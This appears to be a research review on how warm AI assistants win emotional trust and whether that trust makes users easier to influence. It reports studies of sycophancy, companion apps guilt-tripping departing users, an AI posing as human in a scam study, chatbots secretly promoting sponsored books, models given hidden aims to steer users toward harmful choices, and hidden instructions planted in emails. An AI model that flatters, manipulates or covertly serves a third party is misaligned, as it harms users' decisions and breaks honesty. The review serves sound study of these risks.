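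In the main trial, 1,996 people talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the dose, the subject (personal wellbeing or British policy) and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

The table shows how much higher people in the main trial scored with the friendly versions (doses above 0) than with the distant ones (below 0), on scales from 0 to 100.

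| Measure | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not detectable) |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Relying on it or wanting its advice | 2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
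| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

People's emotional trust in an assistant can grow without their finding it more useful. Friendliness made people more attached to the model but did not make it seem more helpful.

The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users or flatter them. Its average sycophancy score rose from 37 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5. The trial can't show how much of the attachment came from friendliness and how much from agreement.

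### Four weeks of conversation

In the first conversation, the friendly versions were 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth they were only 4 points more engaging. The gap narrowed because people became less engaged by the friendly versions and more engaged by the distant ones.

By contrast, sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with friendlier models. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to one in research on addiction, where people can keep wanting something they like less and less. However, most of the increase in sadness, their measure of wanting, came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model for good, so it may partly be a reaction to the farewell.

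People's feeling of being understood, one sign of attachment, fell by 1.7 points a week, and fell faster with friendlier models. A month of conversations with friendly versions brought no detectable benefit to people's emotional or social health.

At the end of the month, people who had used the friendly versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjustment for their inclination at the start. In the single-session trial, friendliness made no detectable difference to this intention a month later, so one friendly conversation doesn't seem to be enough to change it.

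Attachment was strongest at a dose of 0.5. At a dose of 1, people liked the model less and were less attached to it, perhaps because claims of a personal life and displays of emotion seem odd from a machine. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as friendly as theirs at a dose of 0.28. Their estimate is based on another LLM's ratings of replies from 100 models, which also suggested that newer models were friendlier. If the estimate is right, ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the level that produces the strongest attachment.

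The researchers also used a measure that didn't depend on what people said about their feelings. After the last questionnaire, participants could finish at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent chose to say goodbye. Those who did had reported more sadness than the others (66 points compared with 36).

Some of these goodbyes were probably just politeness, since people also say "please" to machines. But the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. That comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials. Within the main trial, goodbyes were most common at the moderately friendly setting but also fairly common at the coldest, so there was no detectable difference between friendly and distant versions overall.

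Averages can hide people who respond much more strongly, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's trend. For 23 per cent of people, sadness rose while enjoyment fell. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a friendly version instead of a distant one, and one more for every 11 who have friendly conversations about personal matters instead of distant ones about politics. But each person's trend in sadness is based on at most four weekly ratings, so some people probably fell into this group by chance.

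Memory of earlier conversations had little effect on attachment. People clearly noticed when the model remembered them, and they saw it as slightly more of a friend, but most other measures didn't change. Friendly versions also seemed more personalised than distant ones even when they had no memory, so people may feel that an assistant knows them even when it has little information about them.

The subject of conversation affected reliance more than friendliness did. People who discussed their personal wellbeing relied on the model 8.6 points more than those who discussed policy, and the gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the last. The gap in comfort with sharing personal thoughts more than doubled. Because the researchers assigned the subject at random, this is better evidence than Telari's that personal conversation deepens a bond. However, the reliance questions covered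 discussing problems and acting on advice, which come up more in personal conversations than in policy debates.

### How common strong attachment is

A trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI gives less clear evidence about personal conversation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to set personal topics, set impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. The results come from the 981 people who finished, out of 2,539 recruits.

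People assigned personal topics from a list, such as what they were most grateful for, ended up slightly less emotionally dependent than people who could talk about anything, after adjustment for how long they used ChatGPT. Those who chose freely could raise whatever was troubling them. This difference in topics might explain why the result differs from Kirk's, though the different comparison group could also explain it.

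The effects of voice are uncertain too. After the same adjustment for time spent, people who used voice were less dependent than those who used text. But voice led people to talk for longer, and longer use was associated with greater dependence, so adjusting for time may hide part of the harm that voice causes. Another version of the paper's abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

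The amount of use better predicted who became dependent. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month more dependent on it and lonelier, and socialised less. Because they chose how long to talk, their attachment or loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Most people showed little sign of heavy use or dependence. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and their average dependence after a week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

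Emotional use of ChatGPT is similarly concentrated among a small group of users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations from OpenAI's records to find signs of emotion such as affection, requests for support or pet names. They looked most closely at about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. On most measures, the majority of these users showed such signs in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only among the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

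Those 6,000 people were not typical. In an earlier sample, most signs of emotion were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text, so emotional use was probably rarer among ChatGPT's users as a whole. The classifiers also make mistakes, and someone can be attached to an assistant without writing affectionately to it. But only a minority of the users the researchers surveyed said they considered ChatGPT a friend.

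Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users over time. Emotional signs became more frequent for a small group, but for most people they stayed about the same or declined. The four steps can therefore happen, but ordinary use usually seems to lead to something much weaker than a close bond.

ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so even one in a thousand would be more than 400,000 people.

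### How training can produce warmth by accident

An assistant can become ingratiating without its company intending it. Developers commonly train LLMs on people's choices between pairs of replies. A reward model, like the one that selected persuasive replies in the British study, learns to predict those choices. Developers then train the LLM to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

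Suppose a user complains about a colleague, and two possible replies are equally accurate, but one starts by assuring him that he was right to be angry. If people choose that reply 55 per cent of the time, a standard reward model learns to score it higher by

ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 0.2.

In a common form of the training, the odds that the LLM writes the flattering reply then rise by a factor of e^(0.2 ÷ β), where β controls how closely the LLM must stick to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the factor is e², or about 7.4. An LLM that wrote the flattering reply half the time before training would write it 88 per cent of the time afterwards. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the LLM.

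Ratings of single conversations make this more likely. In Kirk's trial, the friendly versions had their greatest advantage in the first conversation, so a company that relied on first impressions would overestimate how much people keep enjoying them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's personality because it made the assistant too sycophantic.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that people prefer agreement. They first tested 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51 per cent of cases from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues selected only cases with that verdict, so the figure doesn't show how the models handle quarrels in general.

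Eight hundred people then discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the endorsing version than after the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.61 |
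| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |

People trusted the AI's ability more when it told them they were right, although its agreement was no evidence of competence. Some even described the AI that endorsed them as "objective" or "fair". So cognitive trust in an assistant can also come partly from flattery.

There was no neutral version, however, so it's unclear whether the endorsing AI gained trust or the critical one lost it by telling people they had behaved badly. In a related experiment with written replies, a warmer, more human-like tone didn't detectably raise trust by itself. Agreement may matter more than tone, at least when someone wants to know whether they were right.

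Training an LLM to be warm can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

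The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was wider when users said something that invited sympathy or agreement:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| A statement that they were sad | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

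For example, if someone felt low and thought the Earth was flat, an original model would correct them, whereas the warm version might sympathise and agree.

To test whether any retraining would have caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. Warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a company that ran only those tests could miss the problem.

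Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the trade-off between warmth and accuracy from people, who often soften the truth to be kind. Companies might avoid it by training models on replies that disagree kindly, such as those of skilled therapists, although the researchers didn't test this. Until they do, the warmth that makes an assistant easier to confide in may also make it less reliable when someone is upset.

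### Knowing that the partner is an AI

People feel less close to a partner when they know it is an AI. In Kleinert's second experiment, all participants received answers from an LLM, but some believed that a person had written them. Those who knew the answers came from an AI wrote less and felt less close. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment on empathy with a similar result. AI-written replies made people feel more "heard" than human ones, but lost this advantage when people believed an AI had written them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that people tend to choose a human for empathy, even though they rate AI's empathy higher.

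The strongest results for AI in these experiments depended on deceiving participants about what they were talking to, which an ordinary assistant doesn't do. Labelling the AI as an AI reduced closeness but didn't remove it. Kleinert's participants felt closer to the AI after 15 minutes than at the start, even when they knew what it was. Many of Kirk's participants, who also knew they were talking to an AI, became attached to it.

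A label may matter less to people who are already attached to an AI. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 users of AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first the users saw it quite differently from their own companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Those who thought highly of their companion also tended to think highly of the chatbot. Part of the bond may therefore come from the user's expectations, and someone who has confided in one AI may need only a few conversations to feel comfortable with another.

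## Whether emotional trust makes people easier to influence

The man with the savings liked the assistant that suggested the fund, and he bought the fund without checking it. Concluding that he bought it because he liked the assistant requires two causal links. The assistant's behaviour has to make him trust it emotionally, and that trust has to make him more likely to do what it suggests.

The trials in which Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's friendliness support the first link fairly well, at least over a month. The second link is harder to test because researchers can't randomly assign trust the way they can assign a friendly or distant chatbot. Instead, they usually measure people's trust and check whether those who trust more also change their minds more.

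### Why a correlation is not enough

If people who trust a chatbot do change their minds more, trust may be the cause, but being persuaded could also produce the trust. In the experiment on quarrels, people trusted an AI more after it took their side. Someone an AI has just persuaded also agrees with it, and may trust it more for that reason. It is especially hard to tell which caused which when participants fill in the trust questionnaire after the persuasion, as they often do.

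Trusting people may also differ from others in ways that make them easier to persuade. Suppose 1,000 people talk to a chatbot, and trust has no effect at all on whether they change their minds. (The figures are invented.)

| Group | People | Trust the chatbot | Change their minds, whether or not they trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-going | 400 | 75% | 50% |
| Sceptical | 600 | 25% | 10% |

Three hundred easy-going people and 150 sceptics trust the chatbot. Of these 450 people, 165 (37 per cent) change their minds, compared with 95 (17 per cent) of the 550 who don't trust it. The trusting people change their minds about twice as often, although their trust had no effect on whether they did.

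Researchers often try to get further with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a design's effect passes through trust:

effect through trust = a × b

Here *a* is how much the design raises trust, and *b* is how much persuasion rises with trust among people who had the same design. Random assignment gives a sound estimate of *a*, but *b* is still a correlation, with both of the problems above. If a design doesn't raise trust, the effect through trust is zero however much trust affects persuasion, so that result can't show whether trust makes people easier to persuade.

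Comparing the persuasiveness of a warm and a cold chatbot doesn't isolate the effect of trust, because warm models also flatter people more and make more mistakes. A better experiment would give people a friendly or a distant assistant for some weeks, then have both assistants present the same argument in the same words. Each existing study lacks some part of this design.

### An AI that won more trust and more compliance

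*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied a type of fraud in which criminals befriend someone for weeks before asking for money. For seven days, 22 people exchanged text messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent instructed to hide that it was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app.

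The AI got 46 per cent of participants to comply, compared with 18 per cent for the human partners. Participants also reported more emotional trust in the AI and felt more connected to it. They rated it as somewhat more reliable, but that difference could be due to chance.

These percentages correspond to about 10 and 4 people. Every participant received both requests, so the result depends on those who agreed to one and refused the other. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, only six people account for the difference, and chance would produce a split that uneven about 3 times in 100. If just one of the four refused the AI, the figure rises to 7 in 100, above the usual significance threshold of 5 in 100.

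The comparison also had several confounds:

- Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out before the end.
- The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so the AI may have had the more attractive offer.
- The human partners took part as one of their ordinary work duties. Gressel and colleagues expect real scammers, who have months of practice, to do better.
- Participants sent the AI 70 to 80 per cent of their messages, so the two relationships differed in much more than trust.

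Participants answered the trust questions at the end of the week, after the request. A comparison of averages also doesn't show that the people who trusted the AI most were the ones who installed its app.

The study shows that an AI posing as a human can win affection and a small favour within a week. It is weaker evidence about assistants, since people feel less close to a partner they know is an AI. The favour was also only to install a free app, so the study doesn't show that people would hand over their savings.

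### Trust measured before the persuasion

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with an LLM about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. They filled in a questionnaire about their trust in LLMs before each conversation, which makes it less likely that persuasion produced the trust. People with more trust reported that the conversations had changed their opinions more, and trust had the largest positive effect of all the characteristics in the analysis.

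A conversation can't have caused trust that people reported before it began, although a conversation in an earlier week could have. People who trusted LLMs more also found them more human-like, so they may still just be easy-going people who give generous answers to any question about AI.

"Opinion change" here was also people's own estimate of how much the conversation had changed their views. Their conviction in their original arguments mostly did not change, so Carrillo and colleagues treat the estimate as a sense of having been influenced, which may not reflect a lasting change of belief. Their title's claim that LLMs persuade *only* susceptible people goes further than this evidence. The study had no control group, and in the experiments with debaters, AI clearly shifted people's views on average.

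People who enjoy effortful thought reported more opinion change, which doesn't fit the idea that trust is mainly a shortcut for people who dislike thinking. They may have engaged more with the arguments, or been more willing to admit that an argument had affected them.

*Persuasion at First Sight?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) dealt more directly with stable differences between people. For three weeks, 242 people in the Netherlands could ask a scripted virtual assistant for a recipe every weekday. On days 5, 10 and 15, it also recommended a little-known brand of lemonade. Participants then rated their trust in the assistant, their opinion of the brand and how likely they were to consider buying it.

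On each of those days, people who trusted the assistant more also liked the brand more, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.53. Easy-going participants could produce that pattern by themselves. The researchers therefore compared each person with their own average:

deviation = score on the day − the person's own average

Suppose a woman's trust averages 4.8 out of 7 and she rates it 5.3 on day 10, a deviation of 0.5. A trusting temperament raises her average, but subtracting that average from her rating removes the temperament's effect. The test is whether, five days later, she also likes the lemonade more than usual.

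People whose trust was higher than usual on day 10 tended to have a higher opinion of the brand than usual on day 15, by 0.34 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra trust. A higher opinion of the brand did not detectably predict later trust. This is better evidence for the second link than an ordinary correlation, because it accounts for lasting differences in temperament and gives some indication of which change came first.

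Only one of the four tests gave a positive result. Ischen and colleagues found no such effect between days 5 and 10, and none on willingness to buy in either period. With a P-value of 0.002, chance is an unlikely explanation even after allowing for four tests. But a run of good recipes in the second week could have improved people's opinions of both the assistant and the lemonade.

Trust also didn't grow with use, averaging 4.76 on day 5 and 4.81 on day 15. Nearly everyone used the assistant almost every day, so there was little variation in use to compare. The questionnaire measured whether users considered the assistant expert, unbiased and attentive to their interests. None of these judgements requires affection, so the study is better evidence about trust in general than about emotional trust.

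### The plain assistant that persuaded most

Yazan and colleagues varied an AI assistant's manner but kept its arguments the same. In their experiment, 407 British adults read about a fictional city that wanted to build flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. The assistant, which ran on GPT-5.4, then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks.

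The warm versions added greetings, praise and emojis. The contextualised versions explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. The researchers measured persuasion as the fall in participants' confidence in the experts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The plain assistant persuaded people most. Adding only warmth, or only analogies based on people's backgrounds, reduced its effect by about 7 points. Adding both made it about 4 points less persuasive than the plain version, though that difference could be due to chance. The praise and analogies may have distracted people from the arguments or made them suspect a sales pitch, but the experiment didn't test these explanations.

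Neither addition detectably raised emotional trust or trust in the assistant's competence. People noticed the extra warmth, but they already rated the neutral versions above the midpoint for warmth. So *a* was close to zero in this experiment, and the effect through trust had to be too. The experiment shows that compliments and emojis don't reliably win trust in a session of about 12 minutes, but not whether trust would have made people easier to persuade.

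Unexpectedly, each additional point of trust in the assistant's competence, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 3.5 points more persuasion, but each additional point of emotional trust with about 2.9 points less. Taken alone, the second figure suggests that emotional trust protects people from persuasion.

But the two kinds of trust were correlated at about 0.77, so people with more of one usually had more of the other. Someone a point higher on both would be only about half a point easier to persuade (3.5 − 2.9). The negative figure describes people who felt closer to the assistant than their opinion of its competence would predict. They may have seen it as pleasant but not very capable. Participants also rated their trust after making their decision, so Yazan and colleagues don't treat these figures as evidence of cause.

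The experiment also measured reliance by asking people, before and after the conversation, whether they approved the experts' budget. Of those who approved it at first, between 54 and 60 per cent rejected it afterwards, depending on the version. Warmth and analogies made no detectable difference. Trust in competence predicted who followed the assistant, but emotional trust did not. People with no bond to the assistant were therefore willing to side with it against experts, at least about an imaginary city where a mistake would not affect them.

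### When the stakes are higher

People may take a film recommendation from someone they like but care more about competence when they choose a surgeon. Su's student thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, found a similar pattern with AI. In the experiment, 227 Americans read a conversation in which a woman asked a chatbot about either protecting her online account or wearing a mask on the bus. For each subject, the chatbot gave the same advice in either a supportive or a precise style.

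The supportive style raised emotional trust, unlike the emojis and praise in the flood-barrier experiment. But emotional trust only predicted whether people followed the advice when the risk was low. Trust in the chatbot's competence was the strongest predictor overall.

This is weak evidence about how people treat their own assistants. Participants judged a stranger's conversation, and half finished the study within about five minutes. The scenarios also differed in more than risk, because Anna was over 60 in the high-risk versions and a student in the low-risk ones. Participants may have different ideas about how much help an older person and a student need from a chatbot.

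If the pattern is real, affection alone would not lead many people to risk their savings. But the man with the savings may also trust the assistant's competence at investing, which he has never tested, because it did his tax return well. The pattern also depends on people noticing the risk. An assistant that makes an investment sound routine could keep the man from treating it as a high-stakes decision.

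### Emotional appeals without a bond

Emotional appeals can affect people who have only just met a chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. After only four exchanges, five popular apps answered 37 per cent of farewells with an emotionally manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. A sixth app, designed for wellbeing, sent no such messages.

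The researchers then tested such messages on 1,161 Americans who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after the companion replied neutrally to their goodbye, 42 seconds after it pleaded that it needed them, and 98 seconds after it hinted that it had more to say. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after conversations of 5 and 15 minutes.

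Influence therefore doesn't always depend on a bond, though a bond may still make a difference. De Freitas and colleagues compared the two conversation lengths only for the hint, which exploits curiosity, and people can be curious about what a stranger has to say. The plea appealed to guilt, which a long relationship seems more likely to strengthen. Guilt did not explain any of the extra engagement after these short conversations. The researchers note that longer or more intimate conversations might make such appeals stronger, but adding ten minutes is hardly enough to test that.

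Getting someone to stay for another minute is also a modest form of influence. About half of a sample of people who replied to the plea did so politely, as they might to a person. In a further experiment, people who read the plea were more inclined to stop using the app than those who read a neutral reply (70 points out of 100, compared with 46). The hint did not have this effect. Needy messages from a new acquaintance may put people off, but it is unclear whether someone attached to a companion for a year would react the same way.

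### From minutes of warmth to months of help

Brief experiments on chatbot warmth mostly test whether a friendly tone makes an argument more convincing, and the results so far suggest that it often doesn't. They provide much less evidence about the kind of emotional trust McAllister described between colleagues, which grows out of a record of reliability and care that a chatbot can't build through a friendly tone alone.

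In Kirk's trial, people grew sadder about parting from the friendly models even as they enjoyed them less. An experiment that measured only the first conversation would have missed the growing sadness, so first impressions may be a poor guide to how emotional bonds develop.

In the hidden-persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved people by about 12 points after they had used an ordinary assistant for 12 weeks. AI persuaders moved strangers by roughly the same amount in the experiments with debaters. This comparison is rough because the issues and participants were different, so it could easily miss a moderate effect of familiarity. But if months of use made people several times easier to persuade, the shift should have been larger. The participants were paid to use their assistant, though, and many probably felt little affection for it.

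Trust could also increase an assistant's influence by making people check its recommendations less often, even if no single message becomes more persuasive. Suppose an assistant gives two people the same 12 bad recommendations, whether by mistake or because its maker earns a commission. Each person rejects the ones they check and follows the rest. The wary user checks three-quarters of them and follows 3, while the trusting user checks a quarter and follows 9, three times as many.

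Most persuasion experiments would miss this, because they don't measure how often people ask for advice or whether they look anywhere else before acting on it. Friendliness seems to affect this kind of reliance, but the effect in Kirk's trial was small.

### Who may be most exposed

People who worry about being abandoned and need a lot of reassurance in close relationships score high on what psychologists call attachment anxiety. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, surveyed 168 regular ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25. For each standard deviation of additional attachment anxiety, participants scored higher on three measures:

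| Measure | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Emotional engagement, such as feeling understood by ChatGPT | 0.43 |
| Trust that ChatGPT gives accurate information | 0.27 |
| Changes in their own behaviour because of ChatGPT | 0.19 |

One would expect this pattern if emotional trust made people more open to influence, but the behaviour measured is harmless. The questions were about changes in people's writing style, approach to learning and communication at work, and only the one about writing style mentioned following ChatGPT's suggestions. The study was also a one-time survey that related each measure to attachment anxiety separately, so it doesn't show that emotional engagement led to the changes in behaviour.

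Anxious users were not detectably more worried about relying too heavily on ChatGPT. If they are easier to influence, many of them may not realise it.

Their messages also contained more emotional language, so an assistant might be able to recognise them without asking. The correlation was 0.31, so emotional language accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in anxiety, and counting emotional words would misjudge many people. An LLM that reads whole conversations might do better, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

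Other traits have not reliably predicted who is influenced so far. Agreeable people reported more opinion change in the Italian study, but in the flood-barrier experiment they were less likely to follow the assistant when it disagreed with the experts. Perhaps they tend to go along with whichever source seems to have more authority. Knowing about AI may not protect people from influence. Participants in the flood-barrier experiment who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly trusted the assistant's competence less, yet followed its advice more. These self-ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

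How exposed a person is to influence probably also depends on who else they talk to. About 39 per cent of Wang's participants said they found it easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people, and more anxious participants were more likely to say so. Someone who confides in an assistant instead of a friend may not hear from the person most likely to question a bad recommendation.

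## When an assistant serves someone else's interests

The man with the savings took his assistant for an impartial adviser, although its maker earned money if he bought the fund. The company that runs an assistant writes its standing instructions, which users normally never see, and other people can sometimes influence those instructions too. The outside interest can take several forms:

- In paid promotion, a seller pays the company to favour a product.
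- A company may also want to keep users engaged, because it earns more when they stay longer or renew a subscription. The companion apps that pleaded with users who said goodbye are an example. This needs no outside seller, and it can happen by accident if training rewards flattery.
- Hidden hostile instructions come from an attacker, who plants them in a web page or email that the assistant will read. An LLM receives its instructions and its reading matter as one stream of text, so it may obey a sentence in an email that tells it to recommend a certain fund. In this case the attacker deceives the company as well as the user.

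Even a mild bias can change a recommendation. Suppose an assistant ranks funds by

score = value to the user + w × payment to the company,

where *w* is the weight it gives to the company's income. Fund A would leave the man £100 better off and pays the company nothing. Fund B would leave him £90 better off and pays £30. (The figures are invented.) An honest assistant, with *w* at zero, recommends A. The recommendation switches to B once *w* exceeds (100 − 90) ÷ 30, or one-third.

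If B were worth only £40 to him, *w* would have to exceed 2. So a mildly biased assistant gives bad advice mainly when the options are close, which is also when users are least likely to notice. Each user loses little, but the company can collect its £30 from a great many users.

### Choosing a book

When Velez and colleagues hid political arguments in an assistant's ordinary replies, opinions moved by only about a point. Shopping should be easier to influence, because customers ask for a recommendation and often have no firm preference. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this on 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly labelled a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, and compared five ways of promoting them:

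- A search engine put the sponsored books at the top of each page of results.
- A chatbot showed a sponsored book first in its row of recommendations but described every book neutrally.
- A chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- A persuasive chatbot marked those books "Sponsored", and the researchers warned participants that it would promote some products.
- A persuasive chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing.

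Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models, chosen at random, and the researchers detected no differences between the models. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or swap it for $1. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and offered the swap again.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) | Change in share keeping the book once they knew (percentage points) |
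|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4 | 2.9 | −1.2 (not detectable) |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8 | 3.6 | −3.2 |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2 | 17.9 | about −5 |
| Chat, persuasion with label | 55.5 | 35.1 | −5.0 |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7 | 9.5 | about −5 |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Moving from search to chat made no detectable difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade raised that share by 34 percentage points. Hiding the persuasion cut its effect by about half, from 41 points above chance to 21. That is still far more than hidden persuasion achieved in politics.

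The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who had noticed no bias. With the ordinary persuasive chatbot, 22.3 per cent of people noticed bias, and about 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored:

0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179.

So most people missed the promotion altogether, while those who noticed it could usually tell which book the chatbot was pushing.

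Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the label and warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard errors imply a range from about 12 points lower to 1 point higher, so labels may help a little but clearly left most of the effect in place. The labelled version also ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison depends on the two groups of participants being similar. The detection score for the labelled version is hard to interpret because some participants may have seen the labels but not considered openly declared promotion to be bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments.

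Between 30 and 39 per cent of participants initially kept their book, and the versions did not detectably differ. The researchers conclude that persuasion produced genuine conviction. But many participants probably didn't care much which book they had chosen, since about two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. Sponsorship was also random, so the promoted books were, on average, as good as the others. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share of participants keeping their book fell by 5 percentage points, or about one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels.

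The chatbots succeeded partly by underselling the alternatives. In the ordinary persuasive version, they wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on its rivals, which they described flatly or with added caveats. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot undersold the rivals more, and in those where it tailored the sponsored book's description to the reader more than the rivals' descriptions. Outright false claims were rare. Nearly every sponsored book received lavish praise, so it is unclear from the analysis whether praise helped.

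The chatbots chose these tactics in response to each reader, so the correlations don't prove that the tactics worked. But if underselling does work, it is hard to detect, because a reader who sees one book described warmly and four described dully has no false statement to object to.

### Steering people towards a bad choice

The book buyers lost little, if anything, by taking a sponsored title. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o aims that would harm the user. Their 233 participants imagined themselves in three situations and discussed each with the assistant for at least ten turns. Some considered purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop), while others considered personal difficulties such as a quarrel with a close friend.

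Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. For personal difficulties, the harmful options included withdrawing from the problem and blaming oneself.

One version of the assistant tried to help. A second had hidden instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of established psychological tactics. The table shows the percentage of cases in which people changed their preference.

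| Change after the conversation | Helpful | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Purchases: to the best option | 31.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Personal difficulties: to a harmful option | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Personal difficulties: to the best option | 28.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |

The figures for harmful purchases come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives different figures, 35.8 per cent for the helpful assistant and 62.3 per cent for the one with a hidden aim, without explaining the discrepancy. The gap between the two assistants is large in both sets of figures. The assistant with a hidden aim also did some of its damage by withholding good advice, since the helpful one led many people to the best option.

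Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to manipulate people, because also giving the assistant a list of tactics made no detectable difference to participants' decisions. But even without the list, the assistant had instructions to work out what the participant believed and wanted, and to consider weaknesses associated with their personality, which it knew from a questionnaire. The experiment therefore shows that the list added little to an assistant that was already looking for weaknesses, not what a commercial aim alone would do.

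Most people found even the manipulative assistants helpful. For purchases, 87 per cent said the assistant was helpful when it had only the hidden aim and 79 per cent when it also had the tactics, compared with 97.5 per cent for the helpful assistant. Unprompted, 13 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant had only the hidden aim, and 29 per cent when it also had the tactics. So the tactics may have made the ulterior motive easier to notice without making the assistant more effective.

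Nobody in this experiment spent money or took the medicine. The products had no names or brands, so participants couldn't look them up. People choosing a medicine for themselves would probably be more careful.

### Manipulative moves and their success

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies in which Google DeepMind tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro. The 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India. They considered a public policy, how to divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements to choose.

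About a third of participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive them or invent information. The rest read information cards, which also favoured one side. The comparison therefore shows how much more a biased conversation influences people than biased reading does.

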